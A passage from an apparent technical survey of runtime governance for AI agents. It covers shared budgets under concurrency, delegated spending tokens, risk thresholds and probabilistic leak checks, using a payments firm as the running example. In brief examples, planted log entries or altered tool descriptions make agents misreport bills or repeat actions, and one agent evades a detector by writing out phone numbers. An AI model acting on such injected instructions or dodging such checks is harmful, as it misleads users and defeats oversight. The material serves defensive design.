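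A penalty for a missing ledger entry would not guarantee the entry, because an agent in a hurry might accept the penalty and skip the entry unless the firm made the rule absolute. Penalties also influence only an agent that considers them when it plans, which a language model may not do reliably. For language models, AgentLTL's weighted score, used as a reward in training, is a closer equivalent to such a penalty.

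Tummala and Inclezan's rules have no deadlines either. An obligation applies at every step where its condition holds, and the agent collects points at each step until it complies. Under a direct translation of rule 3, the agent would start collecting points immediately after the payment, when it should still have 60 seconds to comply.

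## How can a budget hold when several agents spend at once?

Rule 4 of the payments firm keeps the team's payments within $50,000 in any 24 hours. A policy engine can evaluate this rule correctly every time and the team can still overspend. In the example below, the team has already spent $49,000 when two agents ask, almost simultaneously, to pay $1,000 each:

| Millisecond | Payment to Northgate | Payment to Westbrook | Team total |
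|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engine reads a total of $49,000 | | $49,000 |
| 5 | | The engine reads a total of $49,000 | $49,000 |
| 10 | Allow, because the new total would be $50,000 | | $49,000 |
| 15 | | Allow, for the same reason | $49,000 |
| 300 | The payment succeeds | | $50,000 |
| 320 | | The payment succeeds | $51,000 |

This is stale authorization. The "allow" for Westbrook was correct at millisecond 15, but the total it was based on had changed by millisecond 320. A faster engine would only shorten the gap between the check and the payment.

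Databases have long been able to stop two operations from overwriting the same record, but that may not help here. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) explains why with a smaller version of the same example. The two payments can leave different accounts and go to different suppliers, so they have no record in common. They conflict only because the rule reads a total that both change.

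Hours can pass between the budget check and the payment if a person has to approve the request. A manager might receive a request for $1,000 when the team has spent $49,000 of its $50,000 budget, and approve it after another agent has spent the last $1,000. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

### Counting payments before they finish

One remedy is to count a payment as soon as the engine authorizes it. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive under a $5,000 cap before any of them has finished. Dogwood's sum operator can add up either completed transfers or requests, and the choice determines whether the cap holds:

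| Transfer | Sum of completed transfers | Sum of requests, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0, allow | $2,000, allow |
| Second | $0, allow | $4,000, allow |
| Third | $0, allow | $6,000, deny |

Summing requests works because AgentCore handles one authorization request at a time in each session, so the first transfer is already in the history when the engine evaluates the second.

The drawback is that a transfer the bank rejects still counts toward the cap until it leaves the time window, as it does under the firm's budget rule in Dogwood.

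Subtracting failed calls from the sum would be unsafe, because AWS uses the same error event for failed and denied calls. Denied calls were never added to the sum, so an agent could request $1 million, be denied, and then spend more because the $1 million had been subtracted.

System designers faced this choice long before AI agents. In the usage control model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004, using a resource can change the facts that later decisions depend on, such as a prepaid balance. They called these facts mutable attributes, which can be updated before, during or after the use. Charging the team's budget before a payment resembles summing requests, while charging it afterwards leaves the same gap as summing completed payments.

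Usage control also lets a system reconsider a decision and withdraw access during use. This suits a video stream better than a bank payment, which an agent usually can't cancel partway through. The model specifies when an attribute changes, but the system's builder still has to prevent simultaneous updates from interfering with each other.

### Why a session limit does not bound a team

An engine that sums requests within a session limits spending only in that session. If the firm's team has five agents, each with its own session and a $50,000 cap, the team can spend $250,000 without breaking the rule in any session.

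The firm could instead cap each session at $10,000. An agent with a $12,000 invoice could not then pay it, even if the other four had spent nothing that day. The caps also limit total spending to $50,000 only if there are never more than five sessions, and the calling software can always open another.

A reliable team budget needs a single total that every payment has to pass through, whichever agent or session it comes from.

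### How MasuGate joins the check to the payment

Peng and Wu's prototype, MasuGate, stands between the agents and the software that keeps the budget and makes the payments, which they call the provider. The provider offers policy authors a set of certified views. These are read-only functions that return current facts, such as how much a team has spent. With suitable names, rule 4 is:

```
policy team_budget on make_payment {
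  deny over_budget when
    budget.spent(principal.team, 24h) + args.amount > 50000;
  allow otherwise;
}
```

The last line is the opposite of Cedar's default. MasuGate's policies allow any action that no rule denies or sends to a person, so an action is allowed if someone forgets to write the rule that would restrict it.

For each view, the provider also declares a "scope", a name for the stored facts that the view depends on. The spending view might have the scope `team-budget:payments`. The provider declares scopes for each action too, and a payment has the same scope because it changes the total. When an agent asks to pay, MasuGate takes four steps:

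1. It works out which scopes the policy and the payment involve.
2. It locks those scopes, so any other request that involves them has to wait.
3. It evaluates the policy with the current facts.
4. If the policy allows the payment, MasuGate has the provider make it and update the total, then releases the lock.

In the race described at the start, the Northgate request would get the lock and bring the total to $50,000. The Westbrook request would wait for the lock, and the engine would then read the $50,000 total and deny the request. Another team's payment would not wait because it would have a different scope. The agent receives only the outcome, never an "allow" that it could use later.

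Peng and Wu call the correctness condition policy-state serializability. It compares what happened with what could have happened if the agents had taken turns. Overlapping requests satisfy the condition if they can be put in some order, one after another, where the following holds for each request i:

```
decision(i)  = policy( request(i), state(i) )
state(i + 1) = state(i) with the effect of request(i), if the decision is "allow"
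             = state(i),                               if the decision is "deny"
```

The effects and the final state must match what happened, and a request that ended before another began must come earlier in the order. The two $1,000 payments, Northgate and Westbrook, have only two possible orders, and in each the policy allows the first payment and denies the second. Neither order allows both, so the run that ended at $51,000 violates the condition.

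Peng and Wu prove that MasuGate satisfies the condition if the declared scopes cover every fact that a policy reads and every fact that an action reads or changes. MasuGate can reject a view that has no declared scope, but it can't check whether a declaration is complete. The proof also assumes that every change to the budget goes through MasuGate. An administrator's script that edits the budget table directly would bypass the lock.

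### Keeping an approval valid while a manager decides

MasuGate treats a payment that awaits approval as undecided, and Peng and Wu tested three ways of handling the wait. They differ when another agent wants the same money. In this example the team has spent $40,000 and an $8,000 payment is waiting for a manager when another agent asks to pay $5,000:

| Method | The $5,000 payment | The $8,000 payment, once the manager approves |
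|---|---|---|
| Recheck the policy after approval | Goes through | Denied, because the total would be $53,000 |
| Hold the whole budget during the wait | Waits for the manager, then denied | Goes through |
| Reserve $8,000 of the budget | Denied at once, because only $2,000 is free | Goes through |

All three methods keep the team within its limit. Rechecking wastes the manager's decision, and somebody may have to start the request again. Holding the budget would block even a $500 payment until the manager answers, although the budget has room for it. With a reservation, the $500 payment goes through, and if the manager says no, the $8,000 becomes available again.

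Reservations work only for things a system can set aside, such as money or stock. They also reduce what other agents can spend while requests wait, so many unanswered requests could reserve the team's whole budget before anybody has paid anything.

In the first test of these methods, one transfer waited a second for approval while a competing transfer needed the same budget and 16 others used different budgets. A single lock on the whole system, held during the wait, blocked all 16. Rechecking let them through, but the competing transfer used the budget first, so the approval was wasted. Holding and reserving both preserved the approval and let all 16 through. Holding made the competing transfer wait about a second, while reserving denied it without that wait.

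A larger test had up to 64 teams, and 10% of the transfers needed approval. Rechecking lost every approval because the test included competitors for the same budgets. Holding and reserving lost none, but slowed as the number of teams grew. With 64 teams, 18.0% of the unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait under rechecking, 12.4% under reservations and 7.5% under holds. Peng and Wu attribute the slowdown to queues in the prototype and the overhead of coordinating through the database. Managers usually take far longer than a second to decide, which gives competitors more time to invalidate an approval and makes holding a whole budget less practical.

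### How much overspending, and at what speed?

Peng and Wu also measured how badly an ordinary check fails under load. In this test, 256 requests competed for a budget with room for 50 transfers. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Method | Transfers made |
|---|---|
| Check the total, then pay | 79.4 |
| Cedar, with the total supplied as context | 80.8 |
| One lock for the whole system | 50 |
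| Budget rule written into the payment code, inside a database transaction | 50 |
| MasuGate, with rechecks or reservations | 50 |

Cedar applied its rule correctly to the totals it received, but those totals were out of date by the time the transfers went through. The test shows realistically how this failure happens, but not how often, since few teams would send 256 requests against one budget at the same time.

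The researchers compared the speed of the three safe methods on 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the transfers involved no extra work, MasuGate with rechecks completed 88.9 per second. The rule in the payment code was equally fast, and the single lock was about 15% faster. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate with rechecks completed 86.4 per second, while the single lock fell to 52.7 because every transfer had to wait for the one before. With the same delay, MasuGate with reservations was slower than with rechecks but 21% faster than the single lock.

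The payments firm would gain little from this because Rule 4 sets one budget for the whole team. All the team's payments therefore share a scope, and MasuGate would process them one at a time, much as the single lock does. But even 50 payments a second is probably far more than a team that pays invoices needs.

A better reason to use MasuGate is that it keeps the budget rule in a policy that people can read and change. Peng and Wu made five changes to a sample policy, such as adding a limit per agent or a check on a risk score. These took 18 changed lines of policy and 4 of trusted code with MasuGate, compared with 22 lines of trusted code when the rule was inside the payment code. Extending the time window from 24 hours to 7 days required no change to trusted code in MasuGate. Peng and Wu wrote the short example programs for this comparison, so the exact numbers mean little. A firm with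 one stable limit could reasonably write it into the payment service, but it would need a developer each time the limit changed.

### The procurement test

Peng and Wu's most elaborate test simulates a purchasing department. In each run, 256 workflows ordered items for eight teams from a shared stock of 16 items. Every order had to stay within the agent's daily limit on running costs, the team's budget and the available stock, and about a fifth of the orders also needed approval. They directed much of the demand to a team with room for only one more order.

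The comparison included two existing systems for governing agents, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, each with its own built-in limit on daily costs:

| System | Orders completed | Orders still valid when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, with rechecks or reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 |

Microsoft's toolkit never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its cost guard checks the limit and charges the agent in one step. It failed to enforce the team budget and stock limits, where the database was updated in a separate step after the check. In every run, one team overspent and the agents ordered more of one item than was in stock. Omnigent exceeded all three kinds of limit.

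These failures depend partly on how Peng and Wu connected the two systems to the database. A developer could have avoided them by putting the budget check and the order into one protected transaction. The cost guard kept to its limit without MasuGate, which supports this explanation.

The workload was a script that used a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds in place of a language model's reasoning. This let the researchers control how often orders collided and compare the systems fairly. The test doesn't show how often real agents' orders would collide, or whether an agent that is out of budget would stop, wait or keep trying.

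### Budgets carried in a token

A system could give each agent a signed spending limit instead of keeping one shared total. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol that does this with tokens, which agents present when they call a tool or delegate work. The person or system that starts a task signs the first part of the token, which lists the permitted tools and sets a budget. An agent that delegates adds another part, which can lower the budget but never raise it.

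A planning agent at the payments firm might hold a token for $50,000 and delegate to five payment agents. If it gave each of them a token for the full $50,000, all five tokens would be valid, because none exceeds the original. The team could then spend $250,000, or more, since an agent can reuse its token for several payments. Prakash states that the budget is a ceiling for each token, not a running balance, and leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

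This follows from the protocol's main advantage, which is that a service can verify a token without contacting a central server. In Prakash's tests, verification took less than a millisecond even after five delegations. But the service then has no information about payments that other services have accepted. Agents can add the actual cost to the token when they finish, but this is optional, they report it themselves, and they have already spent the money.

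In Prakash's security test, AIP rejected all 600 attacks, including forged tokens and attempts to use forbidden tools. None of the attacks tried to overspend by repeating a valid payment. For rule 4, tokens could establish which agents may pay, but the firm would still need a shared total of their spending.

### Payments that leave the database

In MasuGate's tests, the budget and the transfers were in the same database, which can update both together or neither. The payments firm's bank is a separate system. A payment may take seconds, and the connection sometimes fails before the bank responds. If MasuGate held the budget's lock during a two-second bank call, the team could make at most 30 payments a minute.

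Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money before contacting the bank and settling the reservation afterwards. The firm would store each intended payment under a unique number and send the number to the bank, so that a retry cannot pay twice. With $49,000 spent, the Northgate request would reserve the last $1,000 and the engine would deny the Westbrook request immediately. What happens to the reservation then depends on the bank:

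| Bank's answer | The reserved $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Payment made | Becomes part of the day's spending |
| Payment rejected | Returns to the budget |
| No answer | Stays reserved until the firm finds out what happened |

This design returns the money to the budget after a confirmed failure, whereas a sum of requests would still count it. Peng and Wu leave the detailed protocol and its testing to future work.

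*AESP* (Wang, 2026) builds reservations into a protocol for agents that pay with cryptocurrency. A separate process holds the signing keys and the budget totals. It checks the budget and reserves the amount without handling another request in between, so two agents cannot both claim the last $1,000.

The process releases a reservation only if it fails to produce a signature. Once a signed transaction has left the process, the amount stays counted against the budget even if no payment appears to go through, because the agent could still send the transaction to the network later. This rule is stricter than Peng and Wu's proposal and has the same drawback as summing requests, since a payment that never goes through still uses up the budget.

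AESP also handles teams of agents better than a token with a spending ceiling does. When an agent gets a sub-agent, the sub-agent's limit comes out of the parent's remaining budget, and everything the sub-agent spends also counts against the parent's budget. So five payment agents under one planning agent cannot together spend more than the planning agent's $50,000. The firm would again have to decide in advance how to divide the money.

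These guarantees assume that agents cannot reach the signing keys or change the stored totals. Wang has implemented the protocol and written 208 software tests, but reports no experimental results yet. AESP keeps a separate limit for each currency and does not convert between them, so a team with limits of $50,000 and €50,000 could spend both. To enforce rule 4, the firm would have to convert every payment into dollars before reserving the money.

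## How can a rule set a threshold on risk?

"Risk" has two meanings in rules for AI agents. The payments firm's rule 5 makes an agent stop and reconsider when its task has become unusually risky, where risk is a quantity that builds up over many actions. Rule 6 keeps a message inside the company if it probably contains personal data, so risk there is the probability that one action breaks a rule. Software can add up accumulated risk and compare the total with a limit, as it would with money. Adding or multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer, because the correct result depends on whether the uncertain facts tend to occur together.

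### From secret documents to agents

Risk-based access control goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes JASON's proposal as a currency of risk for people who handle secret documents. One unit stood for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. Riskier access would use more units, and an employee who ran out would have to ask a manager for more.

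Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues developed the idea at IBM and the US Department of Defense in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007). They assumed that every access decision involves some uncertainty, which a system should deal with explicitly. Conventional access control draws a single line between allow and deny. A patent from the same group, *System and method for fuzzy multi-level security* (Cheng, Halevi and colleagues), replaces that line with a range. A risk below the range is acceptable, and a risk above it is not. Inside the range, the system can allow access and charge the user for the risk.

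Few organisations adopted such systems. One worry was that people would find it a burden to consider how much of their risk budget each document would use, and another was that they would use up what remained just before it expired. An agent can compare these amounts at every step without tiring. But as Parkinson and colleagues point out, the prospect of an audit does not deter it, so software has to enforce the budget.

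### How RATION sets its limits

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents at the AI search company Perplexity. It focuses mainly on prompt injection. In one example, an agent repeatedly restarts a service because of a planted log entry. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

Before a task starts, a language model sets two kinds of limit. One kind, explicit constraints, comes from the user's request. These can restrict an argument to certain values ("send it to Alice"), limit a single action ("at most $200 per transfer") or limit a total ("at most three emails").

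The other limits come from past runs of similar tasks. RATION lists the tools that agents used in those runs and sets thresholds for three quantities: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text). Each threshold is the 95th percentile, which 95% of the past runs did not exceed, so about one ordinary run in 20 will exceed any given threshold. Between 5% and 15% of ordinary runs will exceed at least one of the three, depending on how often the same run exceeds more than one. If there are fewer than 20 past runs, each threshold is the highest value among them.

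While the agent works, RATION checks each call with an ordinary program that doesn't use a language model. If the call breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool that is not on the list of allowed tools, RATION blocks it and tells the agent which rule it broke. If the call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reread the user's request and decide whether the action is necessary. The agent can then drop the call or propose it again. After each hold, RATION multiplies the threshold by 1.5.

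This is close to what rule 5 asks for. Suppose that 95% of the payments firm's past runs for settling an invoice took no more than 20 tool calls, and that an agent now keeps searching through supplier records. If it insists on continuing every time, the interventions come further and further apart:

| Call that RATION holds | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|
| 21st | 30 |
| 31st | 45 |
| 46th | 67.5 |
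| 68th | 101.25 |

After n interventions the threshold is 20 × 1.5ⁿ, so the agent can make 100 calls after four interventions and 1,000 after ten. The threshold slows the agent and gives it several chances to notice a mistake, but it does not cap the number of calls. This is reasonable for an invoice that really needs 60 calls, but it gives less protection against a planted instruction that also tells the agent to insist.

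RATION takes its explicit constraints only from the user's request, so a firm that wants a cap would have to add a separate rule, such as Dogwood's count of payments in a time window. Du and colleagues suggest that the software should ask a person, when one is available, whether the agent may continue.

### RATION on four benchmarks

The tests used GPT-5.4 on DTap, a benchmark with simulated environments from 14 fields of work, and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. The researchers set the thresholds for each task using past runs of other tasks from the same benchmark.

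| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

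None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks under attack. On DTap, a defence that removes tools before the agent starts let 11.2% of attacks succeed, but its agents completed only 27.3% of the tasks.

Most of RATION's protection does not come from the thresholds on accumulated risk, however. The researchers switched on its controls one after another and measured the share of successful attacks:

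| Controls in use | DTap, telecoms tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit constraints on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| The same, plus explicit totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| The same, plus the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The thresholds stopped no additional attacks on the telecoms tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped some, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. Moving the thresholds from the 95th percentile to the 80th, or to the highest value in past runs, changed the share of successful attacks by less than half a percentage point.

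Thresholds may be more useful when there is no attacker and an agent keeps trying after it fails. In a test with 12 web tasks, the page the agent needed was missing. Without a defence, agents did something unsafe in 10 of the 12 runs, mostly by probing other addresses on the site that the user had not asked about, while with RATION they did so in none. Each attempt at another address looks reasonable on its own, so a rule that checks single calls has little reason to block it. But the test covered RATION as a whole, so its other controls may have contributed.

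A company that is just starting to use agents has no past runs from which to set thresholds. Du and colleagues therefore had a model invent user requests, ran agents on them and set the thresholds from those runs. Attack success rose by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. But on ASB, agents completed only 48.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.0% when the thresholds came from real requests.

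### Do calls and tokens measure harm?

Counts of calls and tokens measure an agent's activity rather than the harm it does. An agent at the payments firm can send $50,000 to a fraudster with one call, while reading 200 old invoices takes 200 calls and harms nobody. Some harm involves no unusual call. In one attack on RATION, the attacker altered a tool description so that an agent would round bills up. The agent correctly looked up the customer's bill of $75.89, then told the user it was $80.

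In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose measuring the loss that would remain after every attempt to undo an action. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract each take one call, but they leave very different losses. A limit that counts them equally is either too loose for contracts or too strict for drafts.

In this design, a trusted program outside the agents charges each action's estimated remaining loss, again at the 95th percentile, to one budget for the whole team. The program refuses any action that would push the total over budget. In the simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, a buyer gets back 75% of an order's value on average, so the average loss is 25%. The 95th-percentile loss is 52%, so a $10,000 order uses $5,200 of the budget.

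The simulation had 50 purchasing agents that all reacted to news of a price rise. Checks on single purchases approved every order, and the team's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With the shared budget, exposure stayed within the limit in all 300 runs. Charging by likely loss also let the agents make purchases worth 1.8 times as much as they could under a cap on face value.

These results depend on correct prices:

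| Error in the prices | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges are half the correct amount | The team exceeds its limit in 32% of runs |
| Charges are four times the correct amount | The agents make only 5% of the proposed purchases, by value |
| The price rise also makes orders harder to cancel, so buyers recover 25% instead of 75% | The team exceeds its limit in 59% of runs |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on the high side when setting charges, because people notice the refusals that excessive charges cause, while charges that are too low cause no visible problem until losses occur.

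For rule 5, the payments firm could count almost none of a transfer between its own accounts as risk, and nearly all of a transfer to a new payee abroad. The agent would have to stop and reconsider when the total risk for its task reached a set limit. This would track what worries the firm more closely than a count of calls. The firm would need figures on how much money it usually recovers from each kind of payment, and leaked personal data is hard to put on the same scale. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that organisations may need separate budgets for losses they cannot convert into money.

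### Trust scores and forecasts

A system can also keep a score for the agent instead of the task. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, would allow an action only if its risk is below the current level of trust. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a simple version of this. In their policy language, a tool can require a minimum trust score between 0 and 1, and their banking example requires at least 0.8 to send money. Every agent starts at 0.8, and its score t changes after each outcome:

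```
normal outcome:     t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
anomalous outcome:  t becomes t × 0.7
```

Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. Below 0.3, AgentCap withdraws all the agent's permissions and isolates it.

Trust falls much faster than it recovers. One anomaly stops a new agent from sending money, and by the formula the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to bring its trust back to 0.8. Denied requests also count as anomalies. In FORGE's medical test, agents often registered for approval only after a refusal. A payments agent that learned the approval rule by being refused would be unable to send money for most of the day.

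With GPT-5.4, the full AgentCap system reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 33.2% to zero. But AgentCap also checks where arguments came from and which permissions an agent holds at the same time, and no experiment measured the trust score's effect separately. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 combinations of settings, and AgentCap isolated the agent after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the combination. That range gives a firm little guidance on which settings to choose.

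Software can also try to predict the rest of a run, rather than score what has already happened. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype that learns a Markov decision process from an agent's recorded steps. This model lists the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take in each one, and the probability of each result. If an agent that fixes software bugs usually searches the code after forming a hypothesis, the model might give that step a probability of 75%. A second program calculates the chance that the agent will eventually succeed and the number of steps it is likely to need. AgentGuard repeats the calculation as new steps arrive, and can alert a person or stop the agent when a calculated value crosses a threshold.

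This would suit rule 5, because a task may be going badly long before it has used an unusual number of calls. The payments firm would first have to define the situations by hand, such as "invoice read" and "approval requested". Koohestani presents a proof of concept and does not measure how accurate the predictions are.

### A probability for each rule

The most general framework for the second meaning of risk comes from Kaptein and colleagues, whose policies return the probability of a violation. One of their sample policies scores the risk of a data leak when an agent tries to send something outside the company. It divides the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read by the top of the sensitivity scale. If the most sensitive file the agent has read is rated 3 out of 5, an outside email gets a score of 0.6.

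The policy engine combines the probabilities p₁ to pₙ from all the policies into one score:

```
v = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)
```

The engine lets the action pass, blocks it, or steers the agent, for example by asking a person for approval, depending on the score. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can combine into a high one. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, and the engine may block an action that no single policy would block on its own.

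The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and often they won't be. If all 20 policies return 0.05 because the agent has read a particular customer file, the chance of at least one violation may be only 5%. If the violations never coincide, it is 100%.

The framework also limits risk across the whole organisation. The expected final scores of all the agents' tasks must add up to no more than a risk budget B. With B = 0.1, the organisation accepts an average of 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment, which could be 100 tasks with a final score of 0.001 each. Within this limit, the agents should do as much useful work as possible. The framework does not specify which task to stop when the budget runs out.

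A bigger problem is that only the score at a task's last step counts. The data-leak policy returns zero for any step that sends nothing outside, so an agent could email a sensitive file, then write a note in the ledger and finish with a score of zero. Using the highest score from the whole task would avoid this.

### Working out rule 6

Rule 6 depends on whether a message contains personal data and whether the recipient is outside the company. Suppose an agent is about to send a summary to an old mailing list. A detector puts the probability that the summary contains personal data between 0.6 and 0.8. From what the company knows about the list, the probability that it has outside members is between 0.5 and 0.7. The company wants to block the message if the probability that both conditions hold exceeds 0.5.

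| Method | Chance of both | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the midpoints, 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 | Allow |
| Multiply the upper ends, 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 | Block |
| Take the worst case | 0.70 | Block |

Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if the facts are independent. Here they may well be related, since people may use lists with outside members specifically for sending customer details. At the high end, 80 of 100 similar cases involve a message with personal data and 70 involve a list with outside members, so both facts hold in at most 70 cases. At the low end, the counts are 60 and 50, so both facts hold in at least 10 cases. Without further information, the chance that both hold could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7.

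Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, automate this calculation for rules in Datalog. FORGE treats each fact in such a rule as true or false, while their system gives each uncertain fact a range of probabilities. It then looks for the combination of circumstances that would make a violation most likely. For rule 6 there are four possible situations:

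- a: personal data and an outside recipient
- b: personal data, but no outside recipient
- c: an outside recipient, but no personal data
- d: neither

Finding the worst case is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximises a sum within limits:

```
maximise     a
subject to   0.6 ≤ a + b ≤ 0.8
             0.5 ≤ a + c ≤ 0.7
             a + b + c + d = 1,  with a, b, c and d all at least 0
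```

The answer is a = 0.7, b = 0.1, c = 0 and d = 0.2. Because 0.7 is above the threshold, the system blocks the message.

The same method can follow data through several steps. In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to a supplier. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, so A leaks with probability 0.1. File B is sensitive only when A does not leak, which adds 0.2 and brings the total to 0.3. Assuming independence gives 0.272. A rule that blocks at 30% or more would stop the transfer under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the independence assumption.

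Assuming independence can cause a much larger error when an agent repeats a step. If a redaction tool has a 10% chance of failure and the agent runs it twice, the chance of a leak may still be 10%, because a tool that missed a phone number the first time will probably miss it again. Multiplying the probabilities would give 1%.

### Computing the worst case fast enough

The linear program doubles in size with each additional fact. Two facts give four situations, and 20 facts give more than a million. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They first rewrite the rules so that every conclusion depends on at most two others. The approximation omits some of the exact problem's restrictions, so its maximum is at least as high as the true worst case. It may therefore block a message needlessly, but it never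 allows one that the exact calculation would block.

The researchers tested it on recorded runs from two benchmarks, one of shell commands and one of agents' tool calls. They kept only runs that were small enough for an exact calculation. With a threshold of 0.5, the methods blocked these shares of the actions whose exact worst case was above the limit:

| Method | Shell commands | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
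| Approximate worst case | 100% | 100% |
| Assume that all facts are independent | 70.2% | 91.9% |
| Turn each fact into true or false first | 70.2% | 95.0% |

None of the three methods blocked anything needlessly at this threshold. The approximation took an average of 221 milliseconds for shell commands and 303 for tool calls. This is hundreds of times slower than a typical FORGE decision, but still acceptable because a language model takes seconds to respond.

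The table shows that the approximation is close to the exact worst case. It does not measure how many real leaks the system would stop, because the researchers generated the probabilities at random and no data leaked. An action that only the worst-case method blocked might have been harmless.

The worst case also becomes too pessimistic over a long run. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of containing sensitive data, the bound reaches 100%, and the firm would have to block the result whatever the files contain. Information about how facts are related can lower the true worst case, as it did when the researchers specified that sensitive files tended to occur together. The approximation took this into account, but the method that assumed independence did not. With a threshold of 0.2, about 39% of the actions that method blocked were within the limit.

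### Where the numbers come from

A probability is useful for a threshold only if it is calibrated. For example, about 70% of the messages that a detector gives a 0.7 probability of containing personal data should actually contain it. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem of their framework, because it requires many recorded runs in which people have marked the actual violations. Kyvvu's product, which builds on the framework, for now treats its scores as a measure of seriousness. A threshold of 0.5 on such a score can still be useful, but nobody knows how many violations it lets through.

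Calibration is easier for a single tool. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest running the tool on test data with known answers and calculating an upper limit for its failure rate. A redaction tool that makes no mistakes in 100 tests could still fail up to 3% of the time, at 95% confidence. The firm would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake to lower that limit to 0.1%.

The method also assumes that the test data resemble the firm's real messages and that attackers cannot influence how often a detector fails. The second assumption is a serious limitation for rule 6. An agent that follows a planted instruction could write phone numbers out in words, and a detector that was right in 97% of the tests might then miss nearly all of them.

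### Who sets the threshold?

The choice of threshold is a decision about costs, and a detector cannot make it. Suppose a leak costs the firm an amount L and holding back a harmless message costs H. If p is the probability that the message would leak personal data, sending it has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. Blocking is cheaper when

```
p > H ÷ (L + H)
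```

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if a leak costs no more than a needless delay. If a leak costs $10,000 and a delay costs $50, the threshold should be about 0.005. Management's word "probably" in rule 6 is far too lenient for those costs. But if the firm applied that threshold to worst-case probabilities, it would block almost every message, so it would need a better detector or a person to check doubtful cases.

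The proposals leave this choice to different people. Kaptein and colleagues expect a risk officer to set the budget for the whole organisation. Du and colleagues suggest that whoever deploys RATION choose between the 95th and the 99th percentile, depending on how often users are willing to be interrupted. Parkinson and colleagues let the owner of an agent decide how much authority it can acquire, while the organisation's security team decides what no agent may do.

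### Prohibitions that no score can override

A risk threshold allows some violations in exchange for more useful work, so it is a poor choice when a single breach would be intolerable. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* notes that a malicious user may do damage before a risk-based system reacts.

Most systems in this area therefore combine scores with fixed rules. RATION never lets an agent insist on a call that breaks an explicit constraint. The design by Parkinson and colleagues, which they have not yet tested, charges an agent for extra permissions and raises the price as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is access to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic price for extra permissions, and an agent with two pays three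 times the basic price but cannot get the third at any price. What an agent has already read still counts after it gives a permission back, because the information remains in its context.

In Cedar, the payments firm could write a fixed rule and a threshold side by side:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when { context.recipient_outside && context.has_customer_file };

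forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_message", resource)
when { context.leak_bound.greaterThan(decimal("0.5")) };
```

The first rule blocks every message that has a customer file attached and is going to a known outside address, however low the estimated risk. The second covers messages for which the firm has only probabilities. Other software has to calculate `leak_bound` before Cedar makes its decision.

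A fixed rule is only as certain as the facts it uses. If `has_customer_file` came from a classifier that answers yes or no, the rule would still depend on a threshold in the classifier's settings. The firm should base its absolute prohibitions on facts it can look up, such as the folder a file came from or the domain of an email address.

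## How can a rule depend on the task and on facts about the organisation?

Rule 7 of the payments firm allows a payment only if the user's task calls for it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalise this requirement in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Every request has a smallest set of actions that fulfils it, and an agent exceeds its privileges when it takes an action outside that set. They acknowledge that the set is often unknown in advance, so any system that enforces rule 7 has to estimate it.

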